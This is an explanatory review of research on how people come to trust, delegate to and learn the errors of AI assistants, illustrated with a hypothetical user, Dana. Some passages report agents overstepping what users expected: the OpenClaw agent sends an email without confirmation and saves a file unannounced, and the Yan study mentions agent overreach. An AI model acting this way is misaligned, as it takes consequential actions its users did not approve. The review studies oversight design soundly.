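Participants trusted the agent least with the email, and significantly less than with every other job except the schedule. They also had by far the strongest wish for the agent to ask first with the email, significantly stronger than for any other job. Ratings of supervision, predictability and the need to verify did not differ significantly between jobs.

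High stakes alone do not explain the reaction. The submission check had the highest stakes, since a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong file for a grade, yet trust averaged 3.80 and the wish for approval only 2.40. The agent only named a file, and the student could look at it before submitting.

### Delegation regret

All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email job, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user understands what the agent did and accepts that it acted competently, but regrets that it acted without explicit authorization. This differs from "automation surprise", which aviation researchers had earlier described as pilots' confusion when a cockpit system does something correct but unexpected. A better explanation afterwards would not help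 someone with delegation regret, because they already understand what happened.

The schedule was useful, but eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file to their folder without mentioning it.

It is less clear that the agent exceeded its authority with the email, because its task was to write and send one. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". An agent can therefore follow its instructions exactly and still cause delegation regret, because the user may still expect to see the email before it goes out.

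Students also rated the email the least successful job, so some of the lost trust may reflect the agent's performance. But performance probably isn't the whole explanation. Between finding the deadline and planning the schedule, the average success rating fell by half a point and trust barely changed. Between the schedule and the email, the success rating fell by another 0.6 points and trust fell by 0.75. Students may also have rated the email less successful because the agent sent it without asking, and the averages can't separate this effect from that of the agent's performance.

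The distrust does not seem to have spread. Students compared internship offers immediately after the email, and they trusted the AI most with that comparison. In Muir and Moray's pasteurizer experiments, by contrast, distrust of one function spread to others in the same component. Perhaps the students saw sending email and giving advice as separate abilities, or thought a bad recommendation could do them little harm.

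### Separating permanence from visibility

Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show which feature of the email mattered. Sending it was irreversible, another person would see it, and it was an action rather than advice. They also classify the submission check as irreversible, yet that job drew no such reaction, presumably because the agent did not submit anything. The contrast may therefore depend more on who takes the final step than on whether that step is reversible.

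The researchers list other limits: every student did the jobs in the same order, all were computer science students at one university, and the version of OpenClaw they used sent email without showing it to them first. The strong reaction was partly to that design choice. The researchers expect stronger reactions with real accounts, which is plausible. But people who want approval prompts in a 45-minute session may stop reading them after a few weeks.

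They propose a factorial experiment, which would vary reversibility and visibility to others independently while keeping the stakes constant. For an assistant like Dana's, the four conditions might look like this:

| | Only Dana sees the result | Other people see the result |
|---|---|---|
| She can undo it | The assistant moves a private draft to the trash | The assistant sends a meeting invitation that she can withdraw |
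| She can't undo it | The assistant permanently deletes the draft | The assistant emails the draft to a colleague |

People should want more approval in the bottom row than in the top row if permanence matters to them, and more in the right column than in the left if visibility does. If it takes both, they should want more approval only for the emailed draft. The agent would also have to make the same mistakes in every condition, and each mistake would have to do participants the same amount of harm if they left it alone.

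The invitation condition is the hardest to set up. By Waghmare and Sufi's definition, nobody can truly roll back a change that an outsider has seen, so an experiment can make such an action easy to correct but not as reversible as moving a private file.

### What people want from an agent that acts

Researchers at Apple asked more broadly how people want to control agents. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing agents, interviewed eight practitioners, and tested their conclusions with 20 users in a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a researcher secretly played the software. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) describes the 90-minute sessions, in which participants used a chat window to give the pretend agent six tasks that involved booking a vacation rental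 or shopping online. Some tasks were ambiguous or risky, and in some the agent made errors.

The Apple researchers list several ways for a user to intervene while an agent works. The user can pause or stop it, take over, demonstrate what to do, or return it to an earlier step. The researchers treat permission for high-impact actions as a separate form of control.

Participants wanted more control over purchases, changes to account or payment details, and messages to other people, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple studies what real users expect from AI agents* (2026). They also wanted more explanations and pauses for confirmation on unfamiliar websites, even when the risk was low. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would not meet this second preference. In her first week, Dana might want the assistant to pause before changing a setting in unfamiliar software, even though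 she could easily change it back.

Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple study finds users want AI agents that explain themselves* reports that trust rose when the agent paused before consequential actions and fell quickly when it made silent assumptions. But participants did not want to supervise every click. These findings come from what people said and did with one pretend agent. The researchers did not randomly give some people more control than others, so the study is better evidence of what users want than of what makes them trust an agent.

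### Advice and delegation

Someone who likes an AI's advice may still not let it act. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) examined this gap with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read advice from three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation.

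The researchers tailored the advisors to each person's values. For someone who put friendship above achievement, one advisor recommended going to the party because it would show care for the friend. Another also recommended going, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third appealed to friendship but recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

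When participants chose which advisor they would ask about a similar dilemma, 40 percent of their choices went to one that shared their values but recommended the option they did not favor. They picked one that matched both their values and their favored decision 31 percent of the time, and one that matched only the decision 29 percent of the time.

Participants then considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates, and could refuse all three advisors. They refused 12 percent of the time when an advisor would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act for them. The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, so differences between tasks cannot explain the 26-point rise. The drafting question used different situations, so its 27 percent is harder to compare with the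 other two figures.

The preference for the dissenting advisor also disappeared, with the three kinds about equally popular among participants willing to let an advisor act. Refusal rates varied little with who would be affected, at 37 percent for personal messages and 40 percent for decisions about other people. Willingness to delegate seems to depend on more than whether an AI shares the user's values or reaches the decision those values favor.

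These choices were hypothetical, and participants could not see how the advisors would handle the new tasks. The study supports the view that people hold action to a higher standard than advice, but it did not vary whether a person could reverse the action, so it does not show how much an undo button would reduce the difference.

### Algorithms that people can modify

In 2018, before language-model agents were available, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A little control seemed to reduce algorithm aversion, a term they had introduced in 2015.

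In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a different task. They asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a service would rent out in a given hour, based on the weather and the time. Participants could earn up to £5 for accurate predictions. They learned that a computer model's predictions were off by 80 bikes on average. Some had to decide before their first prediction whether to use the model.

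When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 51 percent chose to use it, compared with 74 percent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. A third group always saw the predictions and could change them freely. The average error was 128 bikes for people offered the fixed model, 110 for those offered small adjustments, and 100 for the third group. These averages include people who turned the model down.

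Control helped mainly by persuading people to use a model that predicted better than they did. The people with full freedom still had larger errors than the model's usual 80, so on average their changes probably made the predictions less accurate. Only 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, although 67 of them had access to its predictions. The subtitle of a 2024 paper by Sele and Chugunova, which Bohlen and colleagues cite, describes a similar trade-off: "Increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy of automated decision-making".

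Showing people how the model worked made no clear difference to whether they chose it; 64 percent did with an explanation and 60 percent without one. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that early users may respond more to being able to change an output than to understanding how the model works.

For Dana, the closest equivalent is editing a draft before the assistant sends it. The forecasters made their changes before a prediction counted, so they never had to notice a mistake and reverse it. Also, their choice to use the model measured reliance, which can rise without any change in trust.

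### Whether control calibrates trust

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested control over an agent more directly. In the experiment, 248 people worked on six simulated everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model. The tasks included exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step.

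The researchers varied two kinds of control, which gave four groups. Some people could edit the plan, while others had to accept it. Some could approve or change each of the agent's actions and have it retry a step if they disliked the result, while others let the agent run. After each stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan or its execution to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if people trusted good work and distrusted flawed work.

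In every group, people's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, whether or not they could edit it. Half the tasks began with a flawed plan, so someone who trusted every original plan would also have scored 50 percent. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79 to 97 percent trusted each flawed one. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

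However, this measure overstates how gullible people were. Experts rated the credit card plan only 3 out of 5, but the fully automatic agent still completed that task correctly 78 percent of the time. Anyone who trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome counted as wrong, even though it usually did.

The execution measure is more informative because it compared people's trust with the actual result. In every group, people were right to trust or distrust the result about 65 percent of the time. In the fully automatic group, trusting every result would have been right 54 percent of the time, so people had some ability to spot failures, but user control did not improve it.

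User control improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others. The agent often chose a trip to Japan that didn't match the request. When people could check each action, the success rate on that task rose from about 5 percent to 22 percent, so most people still let the mistake through. In the alarm task, the original plan was correct, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from about 92 to 78 percent. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54 percent of the time with no user control and 56 percent with both kinds, a difference that was not significant.

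Involvement also increased people's workload, and they were less confident in the plan when they could edit it and in the execution when they could intervene. Their general trust in the agent did not change significantly. Their judgments did not improve, so there was no sign that lower confidence had the benefit of making them more alert to errors.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trivia tournament. Twenty-three experienced players competed in teams with AI agents, which could buzz in and answer a question without asking. A wrong answer could lose the team five points and shut all its members out of the question. Teams could mute an AI teammate between rounds, but the muting lasted for the rest of the game.

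Teams generally muted agents that had recently done badly, and they muted more on subjects where the agents did poorly, such as music. When one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence and the correct answer was "Christ", its team immediately asked to mute it. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have if they had left the agents on, gaining 79 percent of what was possible with perfect foresight.

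Teams also made 73 percent of their muting decisions later than a player with perfect foresight would have. Teams usually had no reason to mute an agent until they saw it fail, and because muting lasted all game, it made sense to wait for more evidence. The delays therefore don't necessarily mean that teams trusted the agents too much.

The trivia teams probably calibrated their reliance better because they quickly learned whether each answer was right. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to judge plausible plans and results for themselves. The two studies also differed in the users' expertise, the AI models and the kind of control, so feedback may not be the only reason. Still, users can make better use of a stop button when they know the agent is failing.

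### Testing undo by itself

None of these experiments tested the effect of undo on its own. The study by He and colleagues combined approval before an action with a chance to retry it afterwards. Bohlen and colleagues' participants adjusted predictions before submitting them. Muting a trivia agent did not recover the points it had already lost. Some participants in the study by He and colleagues asked for an undo feature, but they wanted it for reversing their own mistakes while editing the plan.

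Researchers could test the effect of undo directly by giving two groups of new users the same assistant, jobs and errors, but only one group a working undo button. Neither group would have to approve actions beforehand. The researchers would record how many actions users let the assistant take alone, how often they checked the results, and how much they trusted it with each kind of job.

Counting accepted errors would not show whether undo had made people careless. Suppose, as before, that 5 percent of actions are wrong and each uncorrected error wastes 200 minutes. Without undo, Dana lets the assistant take 20 actions alone and can expect one error and a loss of 200 minutes. With undo, she lets it take 100 actions and can expect five errors. If she notices 90 percent of them in time and reverses each in two minutes, she can expect to lose about 109 minutes. Her greater reliance is reasonable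 because she loses less time despite accepting five times as many errors.

The researchers could then remove the undo button after two weeks. If its users immediately became as cautious as people who never had it, they had been comfortable relying on the assistant only while they could undo its actions. If they kept delegating the jobs the assistant did well and took back those it did badly, being able to reverse errors had helped them learn what it could do. If they kept delegating both, undo had left them with more trust than the assistant's performance justified.

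## How people learn what an AI system will do

A user needs a fairly accurate mental model of an assistant to take back only the jobs it does badly. Psychologists first studied such models in individuals, then extended the idea to teams to explain how experts can coordinate while barely talking. Later experiments with AI tested which patterns of error people can learn and what happens to that knowledge when the system changes.

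### Shared mental models in human teams

In 1993, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that teams perform better when their members have similar mental models, because each member can then predict what the others will need and do. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of this research, they described up to four models per person. In Dana's office, these might include the following knowledge:

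- **Task model:** what the team has to do. A client meeting has to fall within both sides' working hours.
- **Equipment model:** how the tools work. The calendar converts an invitation to each guest's local time.
- **Team model:** what the teammates are like. One colleague is careful with prices but slow to answer email.
- **Team interaction model:** who does what, and who tells whom. The colleague proposes a price and Dana approves it.

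Later researchers often reduce the four to two, a model of the task and a model of the team.

To measure how much two people's mental models overlap, researchers can ask each person separately to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related. A program turns each person's ratings into a network of linked concepts and compares the networks. If two people each have ten links and share six of them, a simple overlap score would be 60 percent. Other researchers have people draw the network themselves, sort cards, or fill in a questionnaire.

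In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat simulation. Pairs whose mental models of the task or the team overlapped more later worked together better and scored higher. Better teamwork statistically accounted for the whole link between overlap and performance. This fits the theory that similar models help people coordinate rather than improve their individual skill.

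*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies covering 1,511 groups. After correction for imprecise measurement, the overlap between team members' mental models had a correlation of 0.33 with team performance, which amounts to about 11 percent of the variation between teams. The correlation between overlap and how well teams worked together depended on the method. It was 0.27 in studies that asked people to rate pairs of concepts and about zero in studies that used ordinary questionnaires, probably because a questionnaire records what people know but not how they connect it. However, only five or six studies used each method, and the correlations don't show how much of the overlap came from working well together.

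Similar mental models can also be wrong. Agreement is enough for a convention, such as which side to pass on in a corridor, but two colleagues who agree on the wrong time difference to Singapore will both miss their call. Researchers therefore often measure accuracy as well as overlap, by comparing each person's answers with an expert's or with the known facts.

### Whether an AI has a model to share

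Much of this applies to Dana and her assistant. She still has to know what the job requires, how the tools behave, what the assistant is good at and when it will ask her first. *Let's Think Together!* compared all-human teams of three with teams that included one or two AI teammates, in a simulation of allocating scarce emergency resources. Both kinds of team built a shared understanding in a similar way, through repeated communication. Talking about actions and explicitly stating shared goals particularly helped the teams with AI.

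An AI may have no mental model to share. Psychologists use the term for knowledge that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses to explain and predict events. An AI assistant has stored notes and a language model, and there is no agreed way to compare those with a person's network of concepts. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, give this as one reason few experiments have measured shared models between people and AI. They also point out that an earlier study linking such models to trust relied on people's own ratings of how well they and the AI understood each other.

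Some critics reject the comparison with teammates. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's case for treating AI as a "supertool" instead. A digital camera automates a great deal, yet the photographer controls the picture and is plainly responsible for it. On this view, calling software a teammate makes it less clear who is responsible.

Shneiderman may be right about the word, but the photographer still has to know when the autofocus will miss. The part of the theory that matters most here also still holds, because researchers mostly measure mental models by the expectations they produce. Someone could show Dana ten emails, ask what the assistant will do with each, and then let it process them. If she predicts eight correctly, she has a fairly good model of the assistant, regardless of what, if anything, is going on inside it. Asking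 the assistant to predict its own actions would be a poorer test, since agents do not reliably report their own choices. Whether the assistant can predict Dana is a separate question that depends on what it learns about her.

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) take a similar approach in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*. They distinguish people's mental models from the representations a machine stores, and ask whether the resulting actions fit together. They argue that giving an agent the right documents is not enough, because a plan can stay in a file after the people involved have stopped following it. Dana's assistant might keep scheduling around a product launch that everyone at Monday's meeting agreed to postpone. The researchers describe a cycle in which collaborators build a shared understanding, act on it, gradually lose it and have to rebuild it. They based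 this cycle on two studies of teams and their own experience with agents, and have not yet tested it.

A human colleague would often notice the drift and ask about it. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models continuing a conversation produced fewer clarifications and acknowledgments than people did. A fluent reply is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has understood Dana's request as she meant it.

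### Learning where a system fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) narrows the mental model to the user's guess about when the AI makes mistakes. It defines a system's error boundary as the line between the cases the system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. For an assistant that fails only on meetings across time zones, the boundary separates those meetings from all others. If Dana misjudges where the boundary is, she accepts some bad invitations and wastes time checking good ones.

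To see how people learn such a boundary, the researchers built a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, colors and sizes went past, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80 percent of the time.

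The correct labels were random, so players could not learn to spot defects and could earn much only by working out when Marvin failed. The researchers recruited 25 online workers for each version of the game and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, so the results describe the more successful players.

One player's record shows how uneven the learning was. Marvin failed on small circles of any color. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles but not on small blue ones. After several more losses, the player learned about the blue ones too, but then made another mistake on a red one. The player began treating all small circles alike only after about 45 rounds, and made the best choice every time from then on. Dana could go through the same stages. Her first botched invitation might teach her that the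 assistant gets Singapore times wrong, and she might need a botched Toronto invitation before she suspects time zones in general.

The experiment compared several kinds of boundary. Players earned less when Marvin failed on two unrelated kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, even though the rule was no more complicated. This may be because more features allow more possible rules. Three features with two possible values each allow 12 rules that combine two features, like "small and circular", and ten such features allow 180. Emails have many features, including sender, length, language, deadline and attachments, so Dana has many more possible rules to consider than the players did.

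With the number of visible features fixed, however, players did better when the rule for Marvin's errors combined more of them. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. Complexity hurt performance when players had to remember separate kinds of failure.

Randomness in Marvin's errors hurt players' decisions more. In one version, Marvin always failed on objects that fitted the rule and never on others. In two more, it failed on only 85 or 70 percent of the objects that fitted. Players still improved with practice in both, but at 70 percent there were clearly more rounds in which fewer than half of them accepted a correct answer from Marvin. In the last version, Marvin failed on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 percent of those that didn't, and the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half throughout.

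That last result may exaggerate how hard the pattern was to see. When Marvin is right 85 percent of the time in cases outside the rule, accepting its answer in those cases earns an average of only 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never fails there. Even a player who knew the rule had little to gain from using it, and a cautious one might have preferred to compute everything. Similarly, at work, if the assistant fails on most time-zone meetings and occasionally on others, knowing about the time zones no longer makes it safe to leave the rest unchecked.

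The game also showed the players after every round whether they had chosen well, whereas Dana may not hear about a wrong meeting time until days later, or may never connect it with the assistant.

Srivastava and colleagues tried to help people learn when an AI system fails by changing what information they saw first. Participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from a computer. The computer was always right in one study and right 60 percent of the time in the other, where it failed under one condition that participants had not been told about. Each study had 90 participants, who made ten decisions after six practice rounds. Some first saw the charts for the proposed flight path, while others first saw the satellite positions, the weather at the landing site and the expected angle of entry.

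People who saw the background first made better decisions and could better tell where the computer failed, and their trust matched its performance more closely. Part of the benefit may have come from knowing more about the landing, which would have helped them without any AI. But in practice, that benefit is hard to separate from a better understanding of the AI. If Dana sees that a client is in Singapore before she sees the hour the assistant proposes, she can more easily catch this error and notice what it has in common with the last one.

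*Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### When an update moves the boundary

An update to an AI system can invalidate what a person has learned about where it fails. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98 percent of the time instead of 95, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor has no way of knowing this, and may now make worse decisions about those patients than before.

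The researchers measure this problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of the cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model got right)

Suppose Dana's old assistant gets 80 of 100 jobs right, and she has learned to check only the 20 it gets wrong. An update raises the total to 90, but those 90 include only 72 of the original 80. Compatibility is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90. The new assistant makes 10 errors instead of 20, but 8 of them are in jobs Dana no longer checks.

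The effect of the update depends on how she was working before it, again assuming that checking a job takes one minute and each error she misses wastes 20 minutes.

| What Dana checks | Minutes lost with the old assistant | Minutes lost with the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 200 |
| The 20 jobs the old assistant got wrong | 20 | 180 |
| Everything | 100 | 100 |

The update hurts users who had made the effort to learn the assistant's faults. It helps users who never checked anything and doesn't affect those who checked everything.

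Even with a compatibility score of 0.90, what Dana knew about the old assistant doesn't help her predict where the new one will fail. The new assistant fails on eight of the 80 jobs the old one got right and two of the 20 it got wrong, which is 10 percent of each. An update that fixed only five of the 20 old errors and introduced no new ones would be less accurate, at 85 percent, but its compatibility score would be 1, and Dana could still catch every error by checking the same 20 jobs as before.

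Bansal and colleagues tested this in the assembly-line game. Players did 150 rounds, and after the 75th the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. The rule for Marvin's errors stayed the same for one group. It became narrower for a second group, so Marvin might fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. The rule changed for a third group and introduced new errors.

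The compatible update improved the players' results. The incompatible one left them worse off than if Marvin had stayed at 80 percent, because they had to discover the new rule by losing money. The harm was temporary, and their performance settled again as they learned the rule. But if an assistant's maker updates it every few weeks, its users might never have time to catch up.

Standard training methods do little to prevent the problem. The researchers trained two kinds of model to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The larger sample always produced a better model, but its compatibility with the earlier one ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76.

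A model normally learns by reducing a penalty for its errors. The researchers then trained the new model with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old model had got right. A modest extra penalty made the new model more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but larger gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked less well, because it copied some of the old model's mistakes.

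Language models make the score harder to interpret, because the same model can give different answers to the same request. If an assistant had an 80 percent chance of success on every job and Dana ran the same 100 jobs twice with no update in between, the second run would succeed on only about 80 percent of the jobs that succeeded the first time, for a compatibility score of about 0.80. A low score after an update may therefore mean that the error boundary has moved, or that there was never a stable boundary to learn.

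Developers can't protect every user's mental model at once. Bansal and colleagues distinguish an update that introduces no new errors from one that introduces none in the cases a particular user trusts the system to handle. If one user reads every contract herself, new errors in contracts won't mislead her, but they may hurt a colleague who has stopped reading them.

Dana could protect herself by keeping some old jobs that the assistant used to get right and running them again after each update. With a compatibility of 0.90, she would see at least one new error about 65 percent of the time with ten jobs and about 88 percent with 20. But she would have to know that an update had happened, and a single failure might only reflect the assistant's ordinary inconsistency.

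Chatbot users notice when a familiar model disappears. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers the older model back. But many of them missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, so the episode is better evidence that people get attached to a model than that they lose track of its errors.

### Carrying expectations from one task to another

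A general assistant does too many kinds of tasks for anyone to learn separately where it succeeds and fails at each. A new user has to guess how it will do on one kind of task from how it did on another, or from no experience at all. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues measured such guesses in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). In January 2023, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners.

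One-third of the workers never learned how their partner had done. On average, they guessed that another person would get 0.8 more questions right per set than they had, and that an AI would get 3.0 more. Workers who saw the real scores adjusted their guesses quickly over the first four to six sets, or 48 to 72 questions, and slowly after that. Even at the end, they rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than human partners who had done about as well.

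People also expected an AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. This assumption is risky because an AI system can do well on hard tasks and fail on easier ones. Suppose Dana's assistant gets 95 percent of summaries right but only 75 percent of scheduling jobs. If she has seen only the summaries and assumes it is as reliable at scheduling, she will expect one error in 20 scheduling jobs instead of five.

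The language models in the trivia study are long out of date, and today's users have had years of experience with chatbots, so the size of the overestimate may have changed. Better models do not necessarily make people's guesses more accurate. If a new model improves mainly on tasks people already expected it to manage, its remaining errors will be the ones that surprise them.

Earlier work that Kelly and colleagues cite suggests that some of the surprises arise because people base their first guesses about what an AI can do on their own knowledge and abilities. This works fairly well for judging other people, since a colleague who can negotiate a contract can nearly always read a calendar. With AI, a failure on an easy job is weaker evidence about harder ones. The people who bid for the diagram tool seem to have accepted this after watching it work, but a new user deciding whether to hand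 over a first job hasn't seen the AI work.

Distrust may also carry over only between functions that a user sees as the same ability, which would fit the pasteurizer and OpenClaw experiments. If so, how a product groups its features could affect what users conclude from a mistake. If the assistant presents email and scheduling as one "communications" tool, Dana may stop trusting it with both after a botched invitation, even though the mistake taught her about only one of them.

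## How AI systems learn a person's preferences and tolerances

The other half of the third claim is that the assistant also adapts to Dana, by learning her preferences (what she wants) and her tolerances (what she will put up with). Her own learning, such as checking invitations to Singapore, doesn't require this. She might prefer two-line emails and tolerate five-line ones, but not tolerate the assistant emailing a client before she has read the draft.

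AI systems can learn a person's preferences more easily than their tolerances. A person can state a preference in a sentence, and the emails they write themselves are examples of it. A tolerance is a limit, and each event shows only whether it was within that limit. If a person accepts a report that is ten minutes late but complains about one that is thirty minutes late, their limit is somewhere between the two, whereas an assistant that was never late would learn nothing about it.

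*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that users seldom state how they want an assistant to ask, explain and act. They reveal it by correcting the assistant or accepting a shortcut without objecting. A user may not know her own limit until something crosses it, and the limit may change when she has a deadline that week.

### Assistance games

The main formal theory of this kind of learning is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. Both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *h*, *m*; *θ*), which depends on the situation *s*, the person's action *h*, the machine's action *m* and the person's preferences *θ*. The machine starts with a probability for each possible *θ* and updates it when the person acts:

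P(*θ* given *h*) is proportional to P(*h* given *θ*) × P(*θ*)

An AI assistant's conclusions about a person's preferences depend on its assumptions about why the person acts as they do. Suppose Dana sends an assistant's draft without editing it, and the assistant initially thought she was equally likely to like its formal tone or merely tolerate it. If she would leave the draft alone 90 percent of the time when she likes the tone and 60 percent of the time when she doesn't, the chance that she likes it rises only from 50 to 60 percent. If the assistant wrongly assumes that she would leave the draft alone just 10 percent of the time when she dislikes the tone, it will estimate the chance at 90 percent.

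A person who knows the machine is learning may also act differently to teach it. In the 2016 paper's example, a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50.

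In the same way, Dana might rewrite a whole draft on the first morning to show the assistant her style, even if changing one word would be enough. This works only if the assistant treats the rewrite as a lesson. Conversely, she may click "yes" in a hurry without realizing that the assistant will learn from it.

The theory also assumes that the person knows *θ* from the start, but Chen and colleagues argue in their paper on human-AI workflows that preferences emerge through interaction. Dana may find out that she dislikes 8 a.m. meetings only after the assistant books one.

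### Instructions and stored memory

A written instruction such as "never email a client without asking me" leaves the assistant little to infer, but it covers only the cases the user thought of. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. User-written rules blocked less overreach than user approval of each action or automatic review by a model.

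Assistants can also keep notes on what users do. Li and colleagues tested this with four simulated users, whose habits came from characters in two television comedies. Each user had 99 sessions with an assistant over a fictional four months. The assistant had to choose settings for 14 behaviors, such as how much detail to give, whether to send unrequested reminders and when to act alone. The users reacted to what it did but never named the setting they wanted. Random choices would have been right 45 percent of the time.

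| What the assistant had | Right setting | Right both at work and in personal life, where these differed | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50% | 22% | 11% |
| Three memory systems that search past sessions | 50% | 20–22% | 11–15% |
| One file of notes, read in full | 59% | 14% | 25% |
| The correct setting, stated outright | 99% | 99% | 98% |

Searching failed because it found events on the same topic instead of the user's reactions to them. One user had objected to an unrequested reminder, and all four memory systems had stored the objection. The three that relied on searching didn't retrieve it when the assistant next had to decide how often to send reminders, and the assistant chose to send many. In a sample of decisions, the assistant received a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 cases with searching, compared with 60 of 111 with the file.

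The file helped the assistant keep up with changes, but it didn't help it keep work and personal life separate. During a personal task, one user asked to deal with one thing at a time. This went into the file as a general rule, and the assistant then usually applied it at work, where the user wanted something else. Similarly, if Dana lets the assistant text her brother without asking, the note "Dana doesn't need to see messages first" could lead it to email a client without showing her first.

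A model can also identify a preference correctly and still not follow it. For five settings, including short answers and hidden reasoning, the assistants followed the setting well only 60 percent of the time, even when they had been told the setting and had selected it correctly. One assistant selected the hidden-reasoning setting and then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day".

Memory works better when users complain openly. In *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), 100 simulated users worked with an agent through 20 problem-solving sessions on each of five kinds of problem. Whenever the agent broke one of a user's three preferences, the user restated it. After each session, the agent wrote notes on what it had learned and read them before the next. With Llama 3.3, an older Meta model, the notes reduced corrections from 3.0 to 2.0 per session and raised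 the share of problems solved from 42 to 46 percent. The benefit grew fastest in the first five sessions, which suggests that an assistant can learn stated preferences quickly enough to help early in a collaboration.

Mehri and colleagues also had 19 people work through three sessions. The typical coding conversation shortened from 8 turns to 6 with memory and lengthened from 8 to 10 without it. Participants found memory less helpful when the tasks varied, and less effective than repeating a preference. The researchers had asked participants to adopt preferences and enforce them, which Dana might not bother to do.

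Long records of ordinary behavior reveal some preferences that people never state. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 42 people log their daily lives for four to six weeks and answer 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, then had 54 models guess the answers. On average, the models got 35 percent right with no information about the person and 47 percent with the full log. Adding a profile of the person raised this by only 3.5 points, although some of the profile may already have been clear from the log.

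The best model got 55 percent right from the log alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 73 percent, when given the log, the profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's own survey answers. These figures are somewhat inflated because about half the events in the logs were synthetic, and the researchers wrote some of them to hint at the survey answers. When they removed the synthetic events, the accuracy of four models using the log alone fell by 2 to 11 points.

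### Questions and edits

An assistant that isn't sure what Dana's behavior means can ask her. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) studied an agent that helps people think through major life decisions. The agent normally tracks whether someone has talked about feelings, practical constraints and past experience, and steers the conversation toward whichever has come up least. The researchers had it pause before changing direction, describe the pattern it had noticed, and ask the user for the reason.

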